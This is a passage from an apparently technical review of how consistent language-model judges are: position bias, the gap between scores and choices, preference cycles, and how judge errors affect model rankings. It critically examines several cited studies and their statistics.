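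A third measure estimates how much an item's position in the input list affects its ranking. It divides the list into regions, such as head, middle and tail, and calculates how often item A ranks above item B for each combination of regions. The difference between the highest and lowest share, averaged over all pairs, was 0.39 to 0.54. This probably exaggerates the effect of position, because three regions make nine combinations and 20 shuffles provide only about two rankings for each. Even if position had no effect and A ranked above B in 80% of shuffles, A would by chance rank above B every time in some combinations and below it at least once in others.

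The researchers also checked how an item's position in the list affected its rank. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model put items from the start of the list in its top five less often than items from further down. Correcting for a preference for early items would therefore have made this model's bias worse.

### Whether two orders predict the rest

Reshuffling every list 20 times and ranking it each time takes many model calls. A plan with fewer calls would rank each list in two orders and make further calls only for lists whose two rankings disagree. This makes sense only if disagreement between two orders predicts disagreement across other orders.

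Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, gave two 7-billion-parameter models 20-item lists from two recommendation datasets, with each list in eight fixed orders. Du measured how much the top ten items varied between two of the orders and compared this with the variation across four orders.

The correlation across lists was 0.60 to 0.72 when the four orders included the original two, but −0.06 to 0.28 when all four were new. Results from two orders therefore did little to predict how a model would treat a list in new orders.

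The higher correlations come largely from using the same rankings on both sides of the comparison. Suppose each order shifts the ranking by an independent random amount. The total shift for two orders would still correlate at 0.71 with the total for four orders that include them, because the totals share two orders. Du's correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 are about what this overlap would produce even if the shifts from these orders didn't predict the shifts from new ones.

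Measuring four orders instead of two clearly improved the prediction, from 0.28 to 0.42, in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset. Du also fixed the eight orders in advance, so another set might give different correlations.

The plan that uses fewer calls did not work reliably either. It makes two calls for every list and four more for each list it selects, so it averages three calls per list if it selects a quarter of them. In 7 of 12 tests, some alternative did at least as well on both of Du's measures of ranking quality with no more calls, and either used fewer calls or did better on at least one measure. The alternatives included choosing lists at random and using the model's uncertainty in a single ranking.

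### What swapping and averaging cost

The standard remedy for pairs is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This takes two calls per pair and keeps either answer from gaining by its place in the prompt, but it discards inconsistent verdicts instead of correcting them. If Qwen 3 8B's flips on JudgeBench were all changes of winner, this method would leave 37% of the pairs without a verdict.

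More calls can break some of these ties. Vardasbi and colleagues asked their judges up to 12 times in each order, or up to 24 times per pair, and took the majority verdict. They then found a way to stop sooner. For 93.7% to 99.3% of pairs, depending on the judge and dataset, a judge gave the same verdict in all 12 runs of at least one order.

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B in both orders, twice, and always picks the answer shown first. A and B then have two votes each. In the third round, the judge picks A in both orders, so A leads by four votes to two. The judge has chosen A every time A came first, and its choice has varied only when B came first. It will probably keep choosing A when A comes first, so B is unlikely to catch up, and the procedure stops after six calls.

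Stopping as soon as one answer was ahead cut the number of calls by 81% on average, to between four and five per pair, with about the same accuracy. Also stopping early on likely ties, identified from the judge's stated confidence, cut calls by 87%, to about three per pair, but slightly lowered accuracy. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.1, at which verdicts vary little. At Yagubyan's setting of 1, verdicts on more pairs would probably vary in both orders, making an early lead less reliable.

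This approach makes extra calls on a pair only while its votes are tied. It also avoids a problem with the plan Du tested, which relied on two early results to predict how the judge would behave in new orders.

For lists, Bito and colleagues compared ranking once with three remedies for the effect of order. Averaging has the model rank the list in three shuffled orders and adds up the points each item earns for its place. Repeated selection asks the model for the top item, removes it, reshuffles the rest and asks again. STELLA measures how position affects the model's choices, then uses the result to correct its rankings. The table shows the results for the Llama model on lists of 25 films. The hit rate is how often the top five included a film the user went on to choose.

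| Method | Calls per list | τ between shuffles | Hit rate in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank once | 1 | 0.64 | 55.6% |
| Average three shuffles | 3 | 0.75 | 54.8% |
| Repeated selection | 25 | 0.83 | 56.3% |
| STELLA | up to 10, plus calibration | 0.12 | 59.2% |

Averaging and repeated selection made the rankings much steadier but hardly changed how well they predicted the user's choices. Repeated selection used 25 calls, while averaging used three. The study did not test averaging over 25 shuffles, so it can't show which method works better with the same number of calls.

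STELLA had the best hit rate, and items had a nearly equal chance of reaching the top five wherever they started in the list. But when the same list was given in different orders, its rankings had almost nothing in common. Part of the reason may be that STELLA uses only the model's top item from each shuffle, which gives little information about the order of the rest. As with pairs, removing the average advantage of certain positions doesn't make individual judgments stable.

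Averaging can also make a ranking worse. Du averaged four rankings and compared the split of top places between popular and less popular items with a target based on relevance. For both models, the split moved closer to the target, on average, on one dataset and further from it on the other. Disagreement between two orders gave some indication of how far averaging would move a ranking, but not of whether the ranking would improve.

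Someone ranking five answers could rotate them, moving the top answer to the bottom before each new call. This gives five orders, with every answer appearing once in each position, and takes five calls instead of the 120 needed to try every order. Rotation does not balance the effect of neighbours, because each answer still comes right after the same one in four of the five orders.

### Scores and choices from the same source

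The form of the question can change the result even when the answers and their order stay the same. Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning and ran both versions 20 times on each of ten pairs of answers, with two judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of pair and judge. Noise alone would probably have changed about one, since the majority of 20 trials nearly always matched the majority of 50 in the main experiment.

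A larger change is to ask for scores instead of choices. In Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), *Peering Through Preferences*, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, in both ways. It scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and in separate prompts it chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if the winner changed. They then converted the scores into verdicts and compared these with the verdicts from the direct choices. People did the same tasks on a smaller sample.

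| Verdicts from scores and from choices | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs | People, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| A winner in one, a tie in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that scores and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs. In most of these cases one method gave a tie and the other didn't; the two favoured opposite answers much less often. Ties were common in the scores because GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most answers a 5 or a 6, which left 57% of pairs with equal scores. There were also ties among the choices, partly because choices that flipped when the answers were swapped were recorded as "equal".

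Even so, the scores and choices agreed only weakly. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 62% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 66% for people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Over all pairs, Cohen's κ calculated from the published percentages is 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.11 for people.

Some of the mismatch between people's scores and choices is probably ordinary disagreement. The paper describes one group as the annotators responsible for rankings, which suggests that different people gave the scores and the choices. When the researchers compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point if only one side said "equal", they found 62.7% agreement. The same rule applied to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between people's scores and choices, so changing the form of the question made about as much difference as changing the person.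 Many pairs were also probably close in quality, since all the answers came from the same model, and the paper reports that pairs with conflicting verdicts were closer than the rest.

The two formats can also draw attention to different qualities. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull. People who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down because it was dense and didn't follow the instructions.

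Bansal and colleagues found a case where the gap between formats didn't average out over many prompts, as it would if it were only noise. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices between answers, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 prompts. People then judged the picks against answers from text-davinci-003. When people chose between answers, the picks based on choices won 45.1% of the time and those based on scores won 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead, the picks based on choices were 0.7 points behind. That difference is too small to show that the order reversed, but the six-point advantage had disappeared.

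### Measuring and repairing the conflict

*TrustJudge* (2025) measures how often a judge gives an answer the lower score but prefers it in a direct comparison. It tries to reduce these conflicts by using probability-weighted mean scores, which Wang, Zhang and Choi also used.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, applied this remedy to a model's scores and choices for videos of robots and for answers to questions about the videos. They counted a conflict when the winner of a comparison had a strictly lower score than the loser. The share of pairs that conflicted was 20.15% with the original scores and 20.46% with TrustJudge's averaged scores.

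This may be because averaging breaks ties. Suppose a judge gives two videos a 3 but prefers the first in a direct comparison. That doesn't count as a conflict, because the scores are equal. If the averaged scores are 2.9 and 3.1, it does count as one, although the judge's opinion hasn't changed. These new conflicts could offset any that averaging removes. A judge can also look more consistent on this measure by failing to distinguish between candidates, since one that gave everything a 3 would never conflict with itself.

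*TrustRoboReward* removes the conflicts by editing the scores. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5, in that order. The middle two scores are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up to get 1, 3, 3 and 5. The edited scores never contradict the comparisons, but only because the method assumes that every comparison is right, so the lack of conflict is not evidence that the scores are accurate.

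The authors argue that the choices can be trusted because they matched expert rankings of the robot videos better than the scores did. This may not hold for texts, because comparing them side by side introduces order effects that scoring them separately avoids.

### Whether a close choice is real

Yagubyan found a sharper gap between scores and choices. The average scores of the two answers in a pair typically differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet on half the pairs the judges chose the same winner almost every time. Yagubyan concludes that asking for a choice makes answers appear to differ in quality when they don't.

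The statistical test behind this conclusion can't support it. The test checks whether one model's answers scored higher than the other's over all 29 pairs. If a judge clearly prefers one model's answer on half the pairs and the other's on the rest, the differences cancel out and the test shows no difference between the models.

The gaps within individual pairs suggest that the judges' scores did contain differences beyond noise. Each average comes from 50 scores with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.12. If the two answers in every pair deserved the same score, noise would produce an average gap of about 0.10. The observed gaps are roughly two and four times that.

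A model can also consistently choose one answer while giving both similar scores, because comparing is easier than scoring. Someone holding two parcels may reliably pick the heavier one without being able to guess either weight to the nearest 100 grams. Yagubyan's answers also scored so close to 10 that neither could score much higher than the other. Wang, Zhang and Choi's results show that answers with tied scores can still differ in quality.

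The two judges in Yagubyan's study also reached the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 pairs (κ = 0.51). Independent random preferences would not match so often. However, both judges came from OpenAI, so they might share a bias toward something irrelevant, such as a certain layout.

When a judge prefers answer A in one order and answer B in the other, and repeats this every time, its choice depends on the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B gave many such verdicts on JudgeBench, and each would look decisive to someone who saw only one order. Offering a tie in the prompt doesn't reliably prevent this, since the judge may still pick a winner each time.

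Swapping the answers and repeating the comparison a few times can separate these cases. If the same answer keeps winning, the judge has a preference between the texts, however small, but only an outside label can show whether that preference is a good one. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the same winner in both orders for about half of the pairs it had scored as equal. A fixed preference for one position can't explain those choices. But recording each of them as a win would give them the same weight as a choice between a good answer and a useless one.

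## Preferences that form cycles, and whether they are noise

A judge that passes both the repeat test and the swap test can still have preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Any ranking of the three must contradict at least one of these choices. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced the coefficient of consistency, ζ, in 1940 to measure how often human judges' preferences form such cycles.

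### Counting cycles from win counts

Suppose a judge compares every pair among n texts once, with no ties, and text i wins sᵢ of its comparisons. In any group of three texts, either one text beats both of the others, so the three can be ranked, or each text wins once and they form a cycle. A text with sᵢ wins beats both of the others in sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 groups, one for each pair of texts it beat. Adding this up over all the texts gives the number of groups that can be ranked. The remaining groups are cycles:

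T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The largest possible number of cycles, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient compares the two:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max.

Suppose that among five texts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three beat D and E, and D beats E. The win counts are then 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0. Five texts form ten groups of three. In 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 9 of these groups, one text beats the other two, so the remaining group is the only cycle. The maximum number of cycles for five texts is 5 × 24/24 = 5, so ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

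| Wins of the five texts | Cycles | ζ | What the verdicts settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.0 | the whole order |
| 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.8 | the best and second-best texts |
| 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 | the two worst texts |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.0 | nothing |

The two middle rows have the same ζ, although only the first of them has a best text. Like ρ and τ, ζ treats the top and the bottom of a ranking alike, so someone who needs only the winner can't use it to judge whether the winner is in doubt.

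Short lists can also look consistent by luck. If a judge flips a coin for each verdict, three texts have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, so on average a quarter of all groups of three are cyclic. A list of five texts has ten such groups, so it averages 2.5 cycles and a ζ of 0.5. Of the 1,024 possible sets of verdicts on five texts, 120 have no cycle and 120 have exactly one. Random verdicts therefore give a ζ of 0.8 or more on 23% of lists and a perfect 1 on 12%. The average ζ falls to 0.25 for ten texts and 0.09 for thirty.

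List length also affects ζ for real judges. If 5% of a judge's groups of three are cyclic, ζ is on average 0.90 for lists of five texts, 0.82 for lists of thirty and 0.80 for lists of several hundred. The share of cyclic groups is therefore easier to compare between studies than ζ.

### Case records ranked by three small models

Pokharel and colleagues measured both ζ and the stability of the final ranking for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. In one task, the models read questionnaire answers from two households seeking homeless services in St. Louis and chose the more vulnerable household. In the other, they read emergency-department records and chose which patient to see first.

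In each run, a model compared a random 40% of all pairs, or about 97,000 pairs for the 698 families. The researchers turned the verdicts into a ranking with Rank Centrality, a method that scores an item highly if it beats other high-scoring items. They estimated ζ from the groups of three items in which the model had compared all three pairs. Each model did a second run on a fresh sample of pairs, and the researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the two rankings agreed.

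| Records | ζ, Llama | ζ, DeepSeek | ζ, Qwen | τ, Llama | τ, DeepSeek | τ, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 698 families | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| 561 young people | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

On a fourth set, of 325 single adults, Llama again had the highest ζ and Qwen the highest τ. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that fewer cycles and a more stable ranking are separate strengths, and that measuring only one could lead to choosing the wrong model.

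Llama's lead in ζ is clear on all four sets. Qwen's lead in τ is large for the families but only about 0.001 for the young people and the patients. Each τ comes from a single pair of runs, so a difference that small is not meaningful. The results for the families are still enough to show that the model with the most cycles can have the most stable ranking.

This can happen in two ways. The model may repeat the same contradictory choices in both runs and so produce the same ranking. Or the cycles may come from random errors that average out. At 40% sampling, each of the 698 families takes part in about 280 comparisons, so a few wrong verdicts barely change its place. The researchers' simulations with artificial data show how strong this averaging is. With ζ fixed at 0.5, the τ between two independent runs rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to about 0.79 with 100.

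The paper recommends that practitioners first compare every pair in a sample of about 30 items. If ζ is high but rankings differ between runs, it recommends collecting more comparisons, which is sound advice. Its claim that more data will not help if ζ is low is too strong. The simulations show that when random error causes the low ζ, a ranking can still become stable and accurate as comparisons accumulate. However, more data can't resolve a cycle that the model repeats every time.

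ζ alone can't tell these two causes apart here. Each pair appeared once per run in a random order, so a judge with a position bias would produce cycles that look like noise. A second model extracted the final decisions, because the judges sometimes named one case in the required format and argued for the other in their explanation. Any errors it made would also have counted against the judges.

The prompt seems to matter more than the choice of model. In *Street-Level AI*, an earlier study of the same households, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) also ran Llama 3 twice on 40% of the pairs and built the rankings with the same method. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was only 0.13 to 0.25, compared with a τ of 0.88 to 0.92 in the 2026 study. The 2025 prompt asked which household should get long-term housing and which should get emergency shelter, and allowed no explanation. The 2026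 prompt defined vulnerability and asked for a short justification, which the researchers found made the verdicts more consistent. They had repeatedly revised the prompts to improve consistency, so the 2026 figures show how consistent these models can be with a tuned prompt.

### Why the share of cycles stayed constant

The paper's other main finding is that the share of cyclic groups hardly changes with the length of the list. The researchers tested this on random subsets of each dataset, from 10% of the items upwards. They prove that under the Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, this share should fall in proportion to 1/n² for a list of n items, which would push ζ towards 1 on long lists. They conclude that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry pattern, in which mistakes become rarer as the distance between items grows.

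The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the researchers drew the subsets at random. A group of three from a random subset is also a random group of three from the whole dataset, so the expected share of cycles is the same for subsets of every size. This would be true even if the data followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

In the proof, the gap between neighbouring items stays fixed as the list grows, so every added item widens the range of scores. With a gap of 0.3, the best of 30 items leads the worst by 8.7 points, and the best of 300 leads by almost 90. Most groups of three in the longer list contain items so far apart that the model never ranks them in the wrong order. Adding more households from the same city instead makes the list denser and leaves its range about the same, so there is no reason to expect cycles to become rarer.

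The observed share of cycles is also consistent with a single noisy ordering. If a judge follows one order but errs on each pair with probability e, the chance of a cycle in any group of three is e(1 − e). Qwen's ζ of 0.79 on the families means about 5.2% of groups were cyclic, which an error rate of 5.5% would produce. A better test would check whether the cycles are concentrated among families with similar ranks, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work in which cycles were more common among items of similar quality.

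### Testing judges without human labels

Researchers can check a judge's output for cycles and swapped verdicts without knowing which text is better. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a test called Sage. It has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed.

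The first of Sage's two measures, intra-pair instability, is in effect the position flip rate. The second, total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, which may include ties. If a judge puts A over B, B over C and C over A in both orders, two verdicts have to change, because each pair is judged twice.

Total order violation is meant to measure transitivity, but it also counts unstable pairs, which are pairs that received two contradictory verdicts. No ranking can fit both verdicts, so each unstable pair adds at least one violation. When Feng and colleagues applied the measures to people, instability reached 0.332 and total order violation reached 6.523 on complex tasks. An instability of 0.332 over 15 pairs is about five unstable pairs, so at least five of the 6.5 violations came from unstable pairs, and contradictions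 between different pairs can account for at most about 1.5. A judge could therefore have a high total order violation without any genuine cycles.

Each question comes with two sets of six answers. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the whole hard set, as when developers sample several answers from one model and choose between them. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard set. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Those models date from 2025, and Norman and colleagues found much smaller order effects in some judges from 2026, though on other benchmarks.

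Feng and colleagues argue that the test can stand in for benchmarks with human labels. Across thirteen judges, instability correlated at 0.80 with results on LLMBar, whose adversarial questions pair a correct answer with an attractive wrong one, and at 0.89 with results on RewardBench 2. Total order violation correlated about as strongly. But the thirteen models differ widely in ability, and a stronger model tends to be both more accurate and more consistent, so the correlations don't show that the more consistent of two similar judges is the better one. In Tiwari's experiment, for example, Llama 3 8B repeated its scores more often than Qwen 2.5 7B but matched people less well.

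A perfect score also does not show that a judge assesses quality. A judge that always prefers the longer answer, or calls every pair a tie, would score perfectly on both of Sage's measures.

A judge that often changes its choice when the two texts are swapped has limited accuracy where each pair has one right answer, as with Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench. A test without labels can therefore rule out a judge cheaply, using the same texts that someone wants to rank. Such a test can replace human labels in the first round of selecting a judge, but the last round still needs them because the test can't show that a judge is good.

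Feng and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to "situational preference", in which the judge applies different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity. When they had judges write criteria for each question before comparing answers, instability fell by 16.1% and total order violation by 11.0%. These reductions fit their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

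### What voting can remove

A cycle caused by noise disappears if the judge compares each pair often enough. For the judge that errs at random on one verdict in five, taking the majority of eleven independent votes on each pair cuts the share of cycles from 16% to about 1%. If a cycle comes from applying different standards to different pairs, more votes will not remove it.

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, give an idea of how much inconsistency voting removes. They asked models to choose between two numbers, two names or two invented cities, using 50 wordings of the question and presenting every pair in both orders. They measured inconsistency as the smallest share of choices that would have to be reversed to produce a consistent ranking. In the earlier example of five texts with one cycle, that share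 is one in ten.

For names, 10% to 28% of choices had to be overruled under almost every individual wording, but only 7% after a majority vote across all the wordings, so much of the inconsistency cancelled out. For numbers, 17% still had to be overruled after the vote. These percentages include choices that changed with the order of the options, so they overstate the share due to cycles.

For numbers, consistency depended heavily on how the question was worded. Only 0.2% of choices broke the ranking when the question was which number the model "would put first", but a third did when it was which number the model "personally" preferred. The first wording suggests a rule, numerical order, which the model almost always followed, while the second suggests none. "Which answer is better?" can be closer to the second wording, which may be why written criteria help.

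### Whether any single ordering could explain the choices

A judge's preferences can be inconsistent without forming a cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter test. If a judge picks A over B in 70% of runs and B over C in 80%, it must pick A over C in at least 80%. If every item has one hidden score, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C, and a larger gap shouldn't make the stronger item win less often. A judge that picked A over C in only 60% of runs would fall short by 20 percentage points, even though A still usually wins and there is no cycle.

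The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this rule. So does any model in which each item has a fixed score, the judge adds random noise from the same distribution to each score, and the item with the higher total wins. A reliable violation rules out all of these models.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such violations in seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. They worded each question four ways, showed each pair in both orders and repeated every prompt several times.

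Even a judge that obeys the rule will sometimes appear to break it, because an observed win rate is only an estimate. Chawla and colleagues therefore estimated how large a shortfall chance alone would produce. They sorted the items by average win rate and fitted a curve that predicts an item's chance of beating another from the gap between their average win rates, requiring only that a larger gap never lower that chance. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and checked how often the simulated shortfall was as large as the real one.

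The researchers rejected the hypothesis that a single ordering fully explained a model's choices for nearly every combination of model and task, even when they analysed each wording and order separately. On jokes, the task closest to judging texts, the average shortfall beyond what chance explained was 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model. On the moral dilemmas it reached 9.2 points. At the other extreme, the shortfall for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations exceeded chance by 0.02 points, which was statistically significant but far too small to matter. A single ordering can therefore predict most of a judge's choices even when it doesn't account for them exactly.

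Analysing each presentation order separately doesn't remove position bias. A joke may be shown first against one joke and second against another, so a bonus for the first position can break the rule even if the model has a single ranking of the jokes. Pooling both orders cancels a bonus that is the same for every pair, but the pooled data also failed the test in nearly all cases.

Chawla and colleagues go further, saying that no single ordering could produce these choices under any noise of this kind. That conclusion depends on the noise being the same for every item. Suppose a judge's impressions of A, B and C average 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations between runs of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. If the noise is normally distributed, A beats B 92% of the time, B beats C 63% and A beats C 74%. The last figure is 18 points below what the rule requires, although the judge has only one ordering. A joke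 that depends on a pun might behave like C if the model detects the pun in some runs but not in others.

Independent noise of this sort can't produce a true cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. The paper gives one example, from the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The model usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The paper reports average shortfalls but not how many of the 19,600 possible groups of three among the fifty items are true cycles. That count would show how much of the problem uneven noise could explain.

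### Several orderings mixed together

Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model has several orderings, each free of cycles, and follows one of them at random each time it chooses. Choices made this way can form a cycle, an effect the Marquis de Condorcet described in elections in 1785. If a third of the voters rank the candidates A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

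To test this, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry orderings to each model's choices. Each ordering's weight is the share of choices that follow it, and a separate share of choices is made by coin flip. The researchers summarised the weights as an effective number of orderings, e^(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of ordering k. This number is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. Weights of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.6.

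| Effective number of orderings | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.00 | 2.85 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.00 | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.88 | 2.81* | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.64* | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.49* | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
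| People | – | 2.57 | – | – |

An asterisk marks a fit that failed the researchers' convergence checks, which test whether repeated searches for the best parameters give the same result.

The best evidence that departures from a single ordering aren't noise comes from a prediction test. The researchers hid every comparison of a fifth of the pairs, fitted a single ordering and a mixture of orderings to the rest, and used each to predict the hidden choices. If a language model's departures were random, the other pairs would not help predict them, and extra orderings would not improve the predictions. The mixture matched or beat the single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

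On jokes, allowing for several orderings improved prediction little or not at all. Chawla and colleagues describe five of the seven models as having several orderings on jokes, but later explain the lack of improvement by saying that the fits on that task were close to a single ordering. Two of the five models also failed the convergence checks, so the evidence for several orderings in judging short texts rests on three models.

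The mixture also leaves much of the inconsistency unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced exactly one ordering, although the same choices had failed the test for a single ordering. On half-lives, OLMo 3 had the largest shortfall the paper reports for any model, 7.7 points, yet its effective number of orderings was 1.00. Something other than a mixture of orderings must cause the inconsistency in these cases, such as uneven noise or standards that change from pair to pair.

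The high counts are also only rough estimates. Two of the values are close to 5, the most the fit allowed. When the researchers tested the method on artificial data with known orderings, it recovered them well in most conditions, but less well when there were five orderings, when the orderings were similar, or when most choices were coin flips.

Cities have only one correct order by population, but in the factual tasks it still took between two and five orderings to fit the answers of four models. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ordering with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the moral dilemmas, where they think the orderings reflect different values. But the fit looks the same in both cases, so finding several orderings is not enough to show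 that a model has several sets of values.

The Denver example also shows that the two explanations may differ very little. If a model sometimes recalls Denver as huge and sometimes as small, we can describe it as having two orderings that differ mainly in where they place Denver, or equally well as having one ordering and an unusually uncertain impression of Denver's size.

The data can't easily show whether a model switches between several orderings or has one ordering with uneven noise, because each prompt contained a single pair. Nobody can tell whether two of a model's choices came from the same ordering, so the fit has to infer the orderings from win rates alone. A listwise prompt would give more direct evidence. If a judge ranked the same five texts 100 times in shuffled orders and most of the results clustered around two or three rankings, that would support a mixture of orderings.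 If the results scattered around one ranking, with one or two texts moving up and down, uneven noise would be the better explanation. The seven models are also small by current standards, and their results don't follow size in any simple way. Gemma 4 31B, one of the largest, had a single ordering on three tasks but more than three orderings on jokes.

Describing people's choices also took more than one ordering, though the study has human data only for the moral dilemmas. The ordering with 59% of the weight gives priority to saving children and pregnant women, while the one with 26% gives priority to saving doctors, executives and others of high status. The remaining 15% follows neither pattern. These votes come from many people, so the orderings may belong to different groups, each consistent on its own. A model trained on text and ratings from such a crowd might reproduce all of its orderings,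 and its answers would then contradict each other between calls even if each person in the crowd were consistent.

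## Ranking whole models from many judgments

A developer choosing a model cares more about which one writes better answers overall than about which of two answers is better. Researchers therefore combine thousands of judgments into one ranking of models. This cancels out many of a judge's errors, but not those that consistently favour the same model.

### Win rates and fitted scores

The method that needs the fewest judgments compares every model with one fixed baseline. All the models answer the same prompts, the judge compares each answer with the baseline's, and each model's score is its win rate, with a tie worth half a win. A model that wins on 300 of 500 prompts and ties on 20 scores 62%. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark of 805 instructions, works this way, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline.

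A round-robin tournament compares every language model with every other one, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the results into one score for each. Leaderboards often convert these scores to Elo points, the unit used in chess ratings. A lead of 40 points means a 56% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

If every pair of models is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores and overall win rates give the same order. This is because, in the best fit, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, and a higher score means more expected wins. The two orders can differ when models have faced different opponents, because Bradley-Terry gives more credit for beating a strong one.

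### When a judge's errors cancel out

Suppose people prefer model A's answer on 70% of prompts and model B's on the other 30%, and a judge agrees with people 65% of the time, whichever model's answer they prefer. The judge will pick A on 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 56% of prompts. Over 500 prompts, the standard error of that share is about 2.2 percentage points, so the judge ranks A first more than 99% of the time.

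In general, if people prefer A on a share w of prompts and the judge's accuracy is a, the judge's expected share for A is

1/2 + (2a − 1)(w − 1/2).

With a = 0.65, the judge's errors cut A's lead to 30% of its true size, but they can't reverse it.

| People prefer A on | Judge's expected share for A | Chance that A ranks first over 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 56% | over 99% |
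| 60% | 53% | 91% |
| 55% | 51.5% | 75% |
| 52% | 50.6% | 61% |

When the models are close, the judge needs many more prompts. If people prefer A on 55% of prompts, the judge needs about 3,000 to rank A first 95% of the time.

Now suppose the judge is still right on 65% of the 500 prompts but is biased towards B's style, so that 150 of its 175 errors favour B. A wrote the better answer on 350 prompts. The judge picks A on 200 of those and on 25 of the other 150, for a total of 225, or 45%. It will rank B first about 99% of the time, and using more prompts would make this wrong ranking even more likely. The judge's accuracy on single pairs is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which kind of error the judge makes.

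In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five judges compared answers from nine models, and people had a clear preference in 23 pairs of models. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with single human votes was low (κ = 0.27), but it picked the model people preferred in 22 of the 23 pairs. GPT-6 Luna had a κ of 0.05. It reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and agreed with people on 7, and it favoured Anthropic's models much more than the voters did. Kendall's τ with the human ranking was 0.89 for Haiku and 0.17 for Luna.

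Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for n judges whose errors all have correlation r, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same result, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) is about 3.5. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about five independent ones (1/0.21). In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one model looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

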